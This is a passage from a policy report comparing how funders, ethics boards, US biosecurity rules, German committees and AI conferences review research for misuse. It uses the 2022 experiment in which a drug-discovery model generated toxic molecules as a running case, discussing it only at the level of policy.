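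NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, a web page with entries from 2026, lists the same three signatories as when the compact launched: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund. None is a government agency, although NTI wants governments and venture capitalists to join. According to NTI, most funders do no rigorous biosecurity review, and private funders often have few or no safeguards. Researchers whom a signatory turns down can therefore still apply to many other funders.

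To help funders keep their promises, NTI and a group of outside experts wrote a three-step review, NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026). Funders apply it only to proposals they have already shortlisted on merit:

1. In a rapid screening, the funder asks whether the project involves a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, would make a biological agent more capable of large-scale harm, or uses an agent whose risks are unknown. If none of these applies, the project goes on to ordinary safety checks.
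2. In a detailed assessment, the funder considers how much harm could follow and how likely it is. Where an agent could cause widespread harm, the project should proceed only if it would be safe and secure, with as little remaining risk as possible. It must also promise substantial public health benefits in the near term that no safer research could achieve.
3. The funder then settles on safeguards with the researchers. These include a plan for handling sensitive results before publication, and a commitment to pause work and notify the funder if something unexpectedly dangerous turns up.

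Researchers can't foresee every result when they apply for funding, and the commitment to pause addresses this weakness of early review. The commitment resembles the advance commitments that Hanke and colleagues propose for biological AI models.

But the guidance does not cover those models. In the rapid screening, funders first ask whether the research is entirely in silico, and if it is, NTI tells them to use any other guidelines they have. NTI also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products such as engineered organisms, and promises a separate framework for it. The compact itself suggests reviewing in silico proposals with potentially harmful applications, so signatories accepted the idea before they had a method for carrying it out. The guidance mentions computational comparisons of existing virus strains as a safer alternative to making a pathogen more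 transmissible. This is sensible advice about laboratory risk, and it also shows why funders have been slow to treat computational work as dangerous in itself.

### What public funders ask about misuse

Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, required every applicant to complete an ethics checklist. The checklist had separate categories for dual use, which here meant possible military use, and misuse, such as terrorism. Applicants who declared an issue had to explain it. Two or more outside experts then screened most proposals in line for funding and could attach conditions to the grant.

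*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) studied 4,936 proposals that had received only conditional approval. Applicants had declared about 8,000 ethics issues, and ethics experts found more than 18,000. The gap overstates how much applicants miss in general, because the study left out the 42% of proposals that experts had approved without conditions. Most of the issues concerned human subjects, personal data, work outside the EU, or health and safety. Dual use and misuse rarely came up, and applicants were worse at spotting them than at spotting the more familiar issues.

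Still, if applicants ticked "no" throughout, experts or the funder's own staff usually reviewed the proposal anyway. For the EU's postdoctoral fellowships, 99.4% of the experts' conditions fell due after the researchers had signed the grant agreement, compared with 26% for grants from the European Research Council. To enforce a condition after signing, a funder has to interrupt a running project, which is harder than delaying one that hasn't started. Horizon Europe replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, so these figures describe an older version of the process.

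In 2005, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, three British funders of biology and medicine, adopted a joint position on misuse. They asked applicants to consider whether others could misuse the proposed research, and told reviewers to look for this risk. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of the country's chemistry and computer science, did not join them.

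The NSF asks about harms least directly. It judges proposals on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", but it defines broader impacts as benefits to society. Prunkl and colleagues observed in 2021 that applicants may mention harms in such a section but have little incentive to. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate unintended consequences, likewise concludes that researchers mostly use these sections to advertise their work.

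The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) reports that the agency was still asking the public how to do so two years later. In its letter, Stanford HAI suggested extending the broader-impacts section to cover harms. Reviewers would ask whether the work could harm society, whether the plan includes a way to detect harm, and whether the team is qualified to deal with it.

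The differences in scope matter for a project like the toxic-molecule software, which is both chemical and wholly computational. The ESR covers such a project, as the toxicity case confirms, and so did the Horizon 2020 checklist, which applied to every field. The British position would cover it if the team submitted it to one of the three funders as medical research, but not if the team submitted it to the engineering council as chemistry. The NSF funds both chemistry and computing, but its broader-impacts criterion does not specifically address misuse.

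A funder following NTI's guidance would consider a new toxin made in a laboratory. The guidance would exclude a model that designs thousands of synthetic poisons such as nerve agents, because the project involves no laboratory work and a synthetic nerve agent is not a biological agent. US agencies have separate rules for high-risk life-sciences research, but the July 2026 policy does not cover most purely computational work.

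### Whether funders can judge the answers

Asking applicants about misuse achieves little if nobody at the funder can judge the answers. At the National Academies workshop in 2025, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that government funders may lack the expertise or motivation to control access to risky capabilities on their own, and he expected them to look to research institutions for guidance. Patangay, whose organisation both funds and builds biological models, said that funders are less able to analyse the risks than the researchers who build the systems and know them best.

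Patangay proposed that funders give researchers tools and training to assess the risks themselves. Imperiale agreed that researchers are the experts on their own work, but said they are optimistic about its value and often unaware of the dangers. Gibson did not think researchers should be responsible for running a system of controls. If Imperiale is right, training will help, but somebody outside the project still has to read their assessments.

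Funders can also pay for expert review and advice. Stanford HAI advised the NSF to recruit extra reviewers for proposals that need them, and thought that adding one or two people to an existing panel might take less time than creating a separate process. The EU had outside experts examine thousands of proposals. It also required researchers in 6.2% of the conditionally approved projects to appoint an independent ethics adviser or advisory board.

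The Stanford results suggest that finding ways to reduce risks is harder than noticing them. Panellists without specialist knowledge of a project were good at noticing risks, but they proposed ways to reduce them for only six of the 35 seed-grant projects. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A general panel asking a few pointed questions is therefore probably better than no review, but judging whether a safeguard is adequate for a toxicity model takes a toxicologist and someone who understands weapons. Such people are scarce however much a funder will pay.

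Specialists also disagree. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, told the National Academies workshop about a report his company wrote with Microsoft on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. Reviewers differed widely on what was safe to publish, depending on their tolerance for risk. He warned that the most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everybody is satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, had the opposite experience. The experts his company consulted agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a funder should decide what reviewers are to judge before hiring them.

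Jaime Yassif of NTI told the workshop that managed access is expensive to build and run, and that academic researchers and small start-ups don't have the money. She wants government funders to help pay for it. Without that help, a team that identifies a danger in its grant application may not be able to afford to act on it.

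## Review by ethics boards and dual-use committees

A research institution can review work that no outside funder pays for, including work that takes only a few hours of computing on a machine it already owns. The 2022 proposal to send impact statements to "review boards" assumes that some existing committee could judge them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, describes institutional review boards (IRBs), biosafety committees and animal-care committees as the "three foundational pillars" of oversight at research institutions in its *Request for Comment* (2026). None of the three is responsible for assessing how outsiders might use a piece of software.

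### What each committee may consider

An IRB protects the people who take part in a study. It reviews a project only if the researchers interact with living people or use identifiable information or samples from them. A team that trains a toxicity model on published data about compounds does neither. If a drug found with the model later enters a clinical trial, an IRB will consider only whether the trial treats its participants acceptably, and by then people may have been using the model for years.

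The board could not weigh misuse even if the project came before it. Under the federal rule on approving human-subjects research, 45 CFR 46.111, an IRB compares the risks to subjects with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But the rule excludes the "possible long-range effects" of using that knowledge from the risks the board should consider. On the natural reading, those effects include a stranger using published results to make a weapon, though the rule's own example is an effect on public policy, and somebody might argue that a poison is different. The rule is also lopsided, because it lets the board count the value of the knowledge but not the harm that applying it might do.

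The limit is sensible because, without it, a board could block a study of drug use or policing if its members disliked the laws that the findings might support.

An IRB could therefore collect dual-use statements and pass them on, but under the federal criteria it could not refuse approval because of one. Amending the criteria would be slow because about twenty federal departments and agencies share them, and most AI drug-discovery projects would still never reach an IRB. It would be easier for a university to have somebody else review research for misuse, since a neighbouring provision lets its officials stop research that the IRB has approved. Stanford did roughly this when it created its Ethics and Society Review.

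Biosafety committees know more about dangerous biology, but their job is to prevent accidents. Under NIH's current guidelines, they review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that NIH supports. They check whether the laboratory can contain what it is making, and staff must report serious accidents. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy. The committees would also cover unmodified disease-causing agents, toxins and prions, but only for research "in laboratory settings" (NIH 2026, table of changes), so they would not cover a project done wholly by computer. Public comment closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet settled the final text.

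Biosafety committees would also need to work differently before they could review research for potential misuse. Since June 2025 they have had to post their meeting minutes on a public website. Publishing minutes makes sense when the concern is laboratory accidents, because neighbours have an interest in knowing what is in the building. But minutes of a frank discussion about how to make a drug-discovery model find poisons could themselves be an information hazard.

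### From a list of agents to a ban

The committees that the US government created for dual-use research of concern (DURC) do consider misuse. The first federal policy came in 2012, after two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded and identify projects that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins and might produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. A second policy, in 2014, gave much of this work to research institutions. Researchers had to report such projects to a committee called an institutional review entity, which assessed the risks and helped write a plan to reduce them. In 2017 the government added guidance on federal review before funding experiments that were expected to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

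These policies covered laboratory work with dangerous organisms. In May 2024 the government combined them into one policy, which had a much longer list of agents and, for the first time, addressed computational research at some length. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational research that could lead to the same dangerous results.

The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research institute in Michigan, adopted the suggestion. Its *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) bans nearly all on-site work with 95 listed pathogens and toxins, so its scientists could do research of this kind almost only on a computer. They may study a listed agent this way without permission unless they can reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, which include making a pathogen more transmissible, making a known toxin more toxic and producing a new toxin.

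If one of these outcomes is likely, the lead researcher must notify the vice president responsible for research protections before starting. The notice must name the agent and explain how the outcome might occur. The vice president consults the biosafety and export-control committees as needed and tries to reply within 60 days. An approved project gets a written plan for reducing the risk, which might change the methods, tighten security or restrict how the team shares its data. The team then reports every year, and breaking the plan can end the project.

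This is close to a dual-use impact statement with somebody to enforce it, and it is only eight pages long. Its two weaknesses are that the lead researcher decides whether to notify anyone and that the duty applies only to research involving something on the list. The list includes ricin and saxitoxin but not nerve agents, so a team at the institute could repeat the 2022 experiment, starting from nerve agents, without having to tell the vice president.

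The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, but the replacement took more than fourteen months. The order also stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end or suspend such projects. According to the University of Maine's summary, NIH would terminate those run by foreign institutions in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

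### The July 2026 policy

In the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) abandoned the list of agents. The policy applies to research with any biological agent that could have one of seven effects and could also do serious damage to society. Most of the effects resemble those in the earlier policies, and the last is recreating an agent that no longer exists. If a project aims at one of these effects, or runs a substantial risk of producing it, federal agencies may not fund it. If the effect is merely possible, the project is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and goes through several reviews:

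1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the project might qualify, the researcher and the institution's review entity write a first analysis of risks and benefits. The entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
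3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place.
4. A single federal review body, independent of the agency, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. If the agency funds the work, the review entity checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. A researcher who finds that the work may have become prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

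The first step has the usual weakness of tiered systems, since researchers can exempt themselves by answering "no". But the government has added a check that most schemes lack. The federal body may audit up to 25% of "no" answers each year, and a researcher or institution that deliberately answers falsely can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. If the body does many of these audits, the results could show how often scientists overlook or hide risks in their own work, which nobody has measured well.

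Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", but the policy applies once someone proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from that research.

The requirements for computational researchers in the meantime are less clear. Institutions with federal life-sciences money have to check all their life-sciences research against the definitions, and the government counts bioinformatics and pharmaceutical research as life sciences, so a team building a toxicity model seems to need to fill in the attestation. If it works only on computers, it can truthfully answer "no" however dangerous its software is, because both definitions require research "with a biological agent", and an audit would find nothing wrong. The government lists an information hazard among the possible harms to society, but this counts only when the research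 also involves an agent.

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, described the policy more broadly in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, where he listed as one of its principles that risks must be assessed and monitored across all biomedical research. For AI, the policy provides only for a group of officials from several agencies to follow developments. It also drops the encouragement to oversee in silico work that had led the Van Andel Institute to write its rules.

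Federal funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance. NIH seems to have missed the date. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes on *Immediate*, its page of regulatory updates for researchers, and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. NIH did issue instructions for the new DNA-synthesis screening policy on 13 November, eight days after that policy came out. Projects that NIH had already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remained paused. The policy itself may have caused part of the confusion, because elsewhere it gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance. Institutions have the same 180 days to set up their review entities, so they may have little time to read the instructions first.

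### Chemistry and private firms

This policy would not have covered the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment. The team synthesised nothing, so the clause on computational work would have excluded it. The molecules also fell outside the government's definition of biological agents, which covers microorganisms, other infectious material, their components, and "biologically derived toxins". That includes a poison from a plant or a shellfish, but not a synthetic nerve agent. A chemist with a federal grant could synthesise one of the 40,000 molecules without triggering the policy, although other laws would then apply.

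The main rule is the ban on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, whatever its structure, as a weapon if somebody intends to use it as one, so it covers new molecules from the start. But the ban depends on intent, and it doesn't assign anyone to review well-meant drug-discovery software for what a later user could do with it. The dual-use policies do assign that kind of review for pathogens.

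The federal review body's expertise has the same gap. The government lists more than a dozen fields for it, including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, but not chemistry or AI. The body may add other fields, but if the government extended the policy to models that predict toxicity now, the body would be short of reviewers who understand toxicity or AI models.

The policy also has a gap for private firms. It binds institutions that receive federal money for life-sciences research, and every year they must report potential or prohibited gain-of-function research to their main federal funder, even if the work is privately funded. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. If it does not, it may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later, which matters little to a firm funded by venture capital. The Congressional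 Research Service notes that no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. The government accepts that stopping private gain-of-function research altogether would require new legislation, and has asked a working group to look at the options.

Of the two gaps, the one for chemistry matters more for the 2022 experiment. NIH grants had supported the company's software, and the policy counts corporations as research institutions, so a similar firm today could well come under it. The firm would then have to check its projects for dangerous biology, but a project like the 2022 experiment would contain none and could go ahead.

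Ekins has said that he was himself the oversight at his company. That is probably normal for a small firm, but in 2022 it meant that the person responsible for noticing the danger was one of those who had overlooked it. A company of that size would have difficulty recruiting five qualified reviewers with no conflict of interest. It would be more realistic for small firms to share a committee or pay to use a university's.

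### Germany's committees

German science organisations base ethics review on possible misuse, whatever the material or discipline. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, published joint recommendations, *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility*. They asked universities and research institutes to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research, and formed a joint committee to support these committees. The local committees consider work whose results other people could directly misuse to do significant harm, for instance to life, health, freedom or the environment.

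A German university team planning the toxic-molecule experiment would have had a reason to consult its committee, since the recommendations also cover research that involves neither a listed agent nor a laboratory. A computer scientist working on surveillance could use the same committee. But a small committee that covers every field at a university cannot have enough expertise in all of them, including toxicology, weapons and machine learning, so it has to bring in specialists.

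The German committees have much less power than American reviewers. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research, and the two organisations chose self-regulation within science over new legal bans. The committees mostly advise, and they depend on researchers to recognise a problem and bring it to them, which would not have helped the 2022 experimenters. Private companies have no duty to take part. Still, the German approach shows that a committee's remit can cover computational chemistry without a long technical definition, provided that falling within it leads to a conversation and not the loss of a grant.

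### Whether vague duties deter useful research

American scientists mainly complain that they cannot tell what the 2026 policy forbids. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict because it is so unclear how officials will apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports both views in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the policy's categories. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research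 into detecting, preventing and treating illness.

The government responds that the policy does not prohibit work on essential medical products or on defences against biological weapons. The policy is also meant to exclude far-fetched dangers. An outcome counts as a potential one only if scientists in the field would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", and not if they would call it technically possible but highly unlikely. This helps, but researchers must still guess what reviewers will regard as serious damage to society, and even failing to recognise an unexpected danger can lead to a five-year loss of funding. A cautious scientist might avoid the subject altogether, and the lost research would go unrecorded.

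The policy is only a few months old, so claims that it will have a chilling effect are still mostly predictions. The suspensions of 2025 give firmer evidence. NIH paused 40 projects that summer, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, which included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public but almost no work on viruses, the main source of concern. One critic alleged that the NIH staff responsible for virology had not reported their dangerous projects.

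That allegation is unproven. But if the critics are right about the list, officials stopped harmless work and missed the work they were looking for. The 2026 policy largely keeps the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so the same could happen again. A dual-use statement would probably have a similar problem if the form contained a broad question, relied on self-reporting, and carried a heavy penalty, because conscientious researchers would report too much and those with the most to lose would report too little.

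Requiring a statement is far less burdensome than a ban, so it should deter less research. How much less depends on what happens after researchers submit it. They have little reason to avoid a topic if they expect only advice, but a strong reason if they expect a pause of a year or more, like the one the tuberculosis researchers faced.

### The case for extending oversight

The US approach to computational work reasonably assumes that a design harms nobody until somebody makes it, so the government can review the laboratory work and leave the software alone. This spares thousands of harmless modelling projects from paperwork and puts the review at the stage where the National Academies committee found the main bottlenecks for pathogens.

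Committee review of designs works only if the people who make them are subject to it. A federally funded team that builds a model and then wants to test its designs will come before a committee. But once the team releases the model, the next user may be a company without federal money, a laboratory abroad or someone who intends harm, and none of them will fill in an attestation. If a model is released openly, its developers may be the last people any committee can review.

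The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a briefing for Congress, recommends extending federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and the private sector. It also recommends that the government set standards for evaluating models and decide whether some biological data should be available only through managed access. The center describes the present risks as low and bases its case on how fast AI and biology are changing. It wants narrow legislation aimed at pathogens that could cause a global mass-casualty event.

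A narrow law would address much of the scientists' objection. Few models could plausibly contribute to a pandemic, and a developer can check for a specific capability more easily than guess what "significant negative societal consequences" means. Extending the 2026 definitions to software unchanged would make the law broad, because almost any model of a virus could potentially help someone enhance it.

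But a law aimed only at pandemics would not cover the 2022 experiment. A new nerve agent does not spread from person to person, so it could hardly cause a global catastrophe, and a legislator might reasonably put pathogens first. To cover drug discovery as well, the law would need a separate trigger for reviewing chemistry research and a toxicologist among the reviewers. Without these, whoever runs an AI chemistry project is left to judge the risk of misuse.

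## Impact statements at AI conferences: the rules and what authors write

AI conferences can reach researchers who never deal with a public funder or an ethics board. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly 39% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry. The conference applied the same rules to these papers as to all others. Conferences also control publication, which researchers badly want. However, they ask about impacts late, when researchers have already done the work.

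Because of these rules, researchers have published thousands of statements about the possible harms of their work. Few of them work on medicines. Of the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, 12 were mainly about health and 12 about computational biology. The statements are therefore good evidence of how researchers respond when asked about harm, but only indirect evidence of what a drug-discovery team would write.

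### From free text to a checklist

In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad consequences for society. They wanted the field to consider "potential nefarious uses" as well as beneficial ones, so the requirement was meant to address deliberate misuse from the start. The section could be any length and did not count toward the page limit.

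The organisers gave little guidance, and some of it was contradictory. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. They offered authors who saw no consequences a sentence to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." About 9% of submissions arrived with no impact section, although every accepted paper had to include one before publication.

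NeurIPS dropped the requirement after a year. The new organisers had surveyed authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They replaced the requirement with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and other good practice, with one question about harm to society: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer "no". The organisers also published ethics guidelines and, for the first time, clearly reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

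Other conferences adopted similar rules, including the main ones on computer vision and computational linguistics (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*). In 2024, FAccT, a conference on the ethics of computing, encouraged its authors to write an "adverse impact statement", because research on ethics can also have bad effects.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on modelling fusion reactors, reproduces the instructions. The organisers reject submissions that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and justify every answer, including "N/A", in a sentence or two. Reviewers take the answers into account, but a "no" is not generally a reason to reject a paper. According to the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors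 need not write a section on broader impacts, and any discussion of harms must fit within the page limit.

The conference's Code of Ethics is more specific about misuse. Under it, authors should consider whether people could foreseeably use or misuse their technology to injure or kill others. Models with a high risk of misuse should be released with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must follow. That is a weak safeguard, since someone looking for a poison would readily agree to a code of conduct. NeurIPS also refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. That ban would not apply to a toxicity model built for medicine, and probably not to the 2022 experiment either, because its purpose was to warn people.

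The code's reading list has only one item under "dual use", the 2022 commentary by Ekins and his colleagues. But under the code, authors should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results. For a model that predicts severe toxicity, much of that information would also help a malicious user.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires free text. Under its 2026 rules, authors must write an impact statement in a separate section, which does not count toward the page limit. If the likely effects are the well-known ones of advancing the field, they may copy a ready-made statement that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

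ICML warns authors that this wording will be apparent if a reviewer later adds an ethics flag, which marks the paper as raising an ethical concern that may need separate review. An ethics committee then comments on the paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject the paper regardless of its scientific quality.

The ready-made wording saves time for authors who have thought about harm and found nothing unusual, but authors who have not thought about it can also use the wording in good faith. If today's ICML rules had applied before 2020 and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had submitted its ordinary molecule generator, the team could honestly have copied the statement, because no one there had thought of misuse.

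More specific instructions could help with this. In 2025, ICML told authors whose datasets contained copyrighted material to address that in their impact statements. The organisers could just as easily add an instruction for authors whose models predict toxicity.

The third large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), has in past years invited but not required an ethics statement. Its review form has a box for ethics flags, and it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Submissions also rose steeply over those years, which may account for part of the increase. Authors who resubmitted rejected papers elsewhere seldom changed the research that a reviewer had flagged.

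### What authors wrote in 2020 and 2021

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020. Half were under about 140 words, and the average was 169 words, or roughly seven sentences. The shortest were two words ("Not applicable"). The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse in detail.

About 10% of authors effectively opted out of writing an impact statement. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, so authors were more likely to opt out where doing so was easier to defend. Statements in health and computational biology papers were longer than average, at around 260 words.

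In a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one hour. Only 16% had asked for outside help.

Neither large study of the 2020 statements directly counted how many authors named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues instead searched for synonyms of "positive" and "negative". They found positive words in 90% of statements and negative words in 80%, and positive words also appeared more often within each statement. They call the method crude, and it would miss any harm that authors described in other words.

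Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements from the same year. They grouped passages by theme until further statements added little, then counted how often some topics appeared. Efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30% of statements, usually as a technical benefit. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and effects on the media, such as fake news, in 6% each. These figures include statements that the work would help with a problem as well as statements that it could cause harm.

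The statements varied greatly in how specific they were, though Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count this either. One team worked through the consequences of its method for parole decisions. Others named only a broad field, or claimed that their work had no negative effects. Some described only benefits until a caveat at the end, such as one noting that any reinforcement-learning method might have military uses and "Our work is no exception."

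Deliberate misuse was a recurring theme, but there is no count of how often it came up in 2020. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "malicious" 113 times, compared with 403 times for "privacy". At most 6% of statements therefore contained "malicious", though authors could describe misuse in other words.

Authors could also overlook how a feature could be misused because they saw it as a benefit. Seventeen of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read mentioned making technology available to more people, nearly always as an advantage. But one team working on image generation acknowledged that easier access would also help people who wanted to misuse the technology. Chat interfaces and free downloads for drug-discovery software likewise help both chemists and people who want to poison others.

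Another team argued that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse already available technology. Applicants to Stanford's ethics review made a similar argument about remote sensing. The argument may well be right in a particular case, but readers can't tell unless the authors compare their method with what a malicious user could already get.

The first count of impact statements that discuss misuse covers NeurIPS papers from 2021. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched those papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 33%. They then read a random sample of 231 statements, of which 33, or 14%, discussed malicious users. If the sample is representative, about one in twenty of all the papers accepted that year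 had a statement that discussed malicious users.

Most of these authors mentioned the same few dangers, mainly fake videos, fake news and surveillance. At least one mentioned biochemical weapons. The dangers authors mention probably depend on what they have read in the news. This was also the weakness of the test Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018.

Even fewer authors acted to reduce the harms they described. The conference had asked for ways to do so, but only 26 of the 231 statements proposed any, and only five described one that the authors had put into practice. In one of the five, they had developed a more efficient algorithm to reduce the energy needed for training. More often, authors left the problem to the people who would use the method, to their whole subfield or to future research. In one paper, the authors asked for an assurance that nobody could use their method for harm,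 but did not suggest how to provide it.

Stanford's first seed-grant applicants, who were writing for a panel that could withhold their funding, discussed dual use about twice as often as the NeurIPS authors did. This is only weak evidence that researchers think harder about misuse when a reader can withhold funding, because the projects and instructions also differed.

The organisers were partly to blame for poor statements because, as Prunkl and colleagues noted, they had hardly explained whether the statements were meant to raise awareness, predict effects or identify unethical work. As a result, some authors covered only effects on their own technical field, and others covered only what might happen within six months.

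Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 industry researchers and found that an emphasis on speed, a lack of support and misconceptions about societal impact all affected whether they addressed it. A better form at the end of a project would do little about these problems.

### Counts since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated these studies on recent NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR papers, or to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the ready-made statement. Such a count would be easy, since the wording is fixed and the papers are public. ICML now publishes the original submission and reviews of every accepted paper, so a researcher could also check whether authors replaced the ready-made statement after a reviewer objected.

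The best recent figures come from EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, which published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed all 3,214 checklists. One mandatory question is whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work, such as dual use, bias or surveillance. For 53% of main-track papers, the answer was not "yes".

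Only 223 of the 1,809 main-track papers had a "no", so about four in ten must have had "N/A", which EMNLP does not require authors to explain. Jinnath and Zhao regard all these authors as dismissing the risks. That is probably too harsh, since a study of grammar in an extinct language may have no risk worth discussing. But when an "N/A" is unexplained, a reviewer cannot tell such a paper from one whose authors did not want to think about the question.

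Authors who answered "no" were supposed to explain why, but 17% left the space blank, compared with only 3% on a question about using AI assistants. Across the whole checklist, 45% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or no longer than ten words. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that short explanations can be good. The 281 main-track checklists with contradictory answers are more telling. For example, some authors denied having used or made any dataset or software, then confirmed that they had documented it.

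A "yes" could be empty too. Some authors supported theirs by pointing to a section on limitations that covered only technical faults.

Research on AI and music allows a comparison between optional and required statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that 37 of 133 papers (28%) at the 2024 ISMIR conference included the optional statement, close to the 33% at NeurIPS in 2021. In 29 of the 37, the authors discussed ethical implications, most often copyright.

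At NIME, a conference on musical instruments and interfaces that requires a statement, 49 of 50 AI papers from 2024 and 2025 included one. Most statements were a single paragraph on topics such as funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and said little about effects on society. NIME's instructions listed those topics, so authors mostly covered what they were asked to cover. Organizers who want authors to discuss misuse need to ask about it explicitly.

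### Free text and checklists compared

Of the three largest conferences, only NeurIPS has replaced a free-text requirement with a checklist, so comparing its 2020 and 2021 papers is the obvious way to look for the effect of the change. The 2020 figures come from Ashurst and colleagues, and the 2021 figures come from Liu and colleagues.

| | 2020: free text | 2021: checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A section on good and bad effects | A checklist; discussion of bad effects encouraged |
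| Page limit | Section did not count | Discussion counted, with one extra page for all new requirements |
| Rejection on ethical grounds | Organisers gave conflicting answers | Possible |
| Accepted papers with a statement | All, though 10% of authors opted out | 33% |
| Median length of a statement | 138 words | 113 words in the main text |

Most authors stopped writing impact statements once they no longer had to, and those who continued wrote less. The real drop in length is probably larger than the difference between the medians, because the 2020 median includes two-word statements written to satisfy the rule, while the 2021 median covers only papers whose authors chose to discuss impact.

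The content of the statements changed less than the new instructions might suggest. NeurIPS now asked specifically about negative effects, but 36% of the 2021 statements Liu and colleagues read still discussed positive ones. Authors still argued that theoretical work has no consequences in 8% of the 2021 sample, compared with 9% in 2020.

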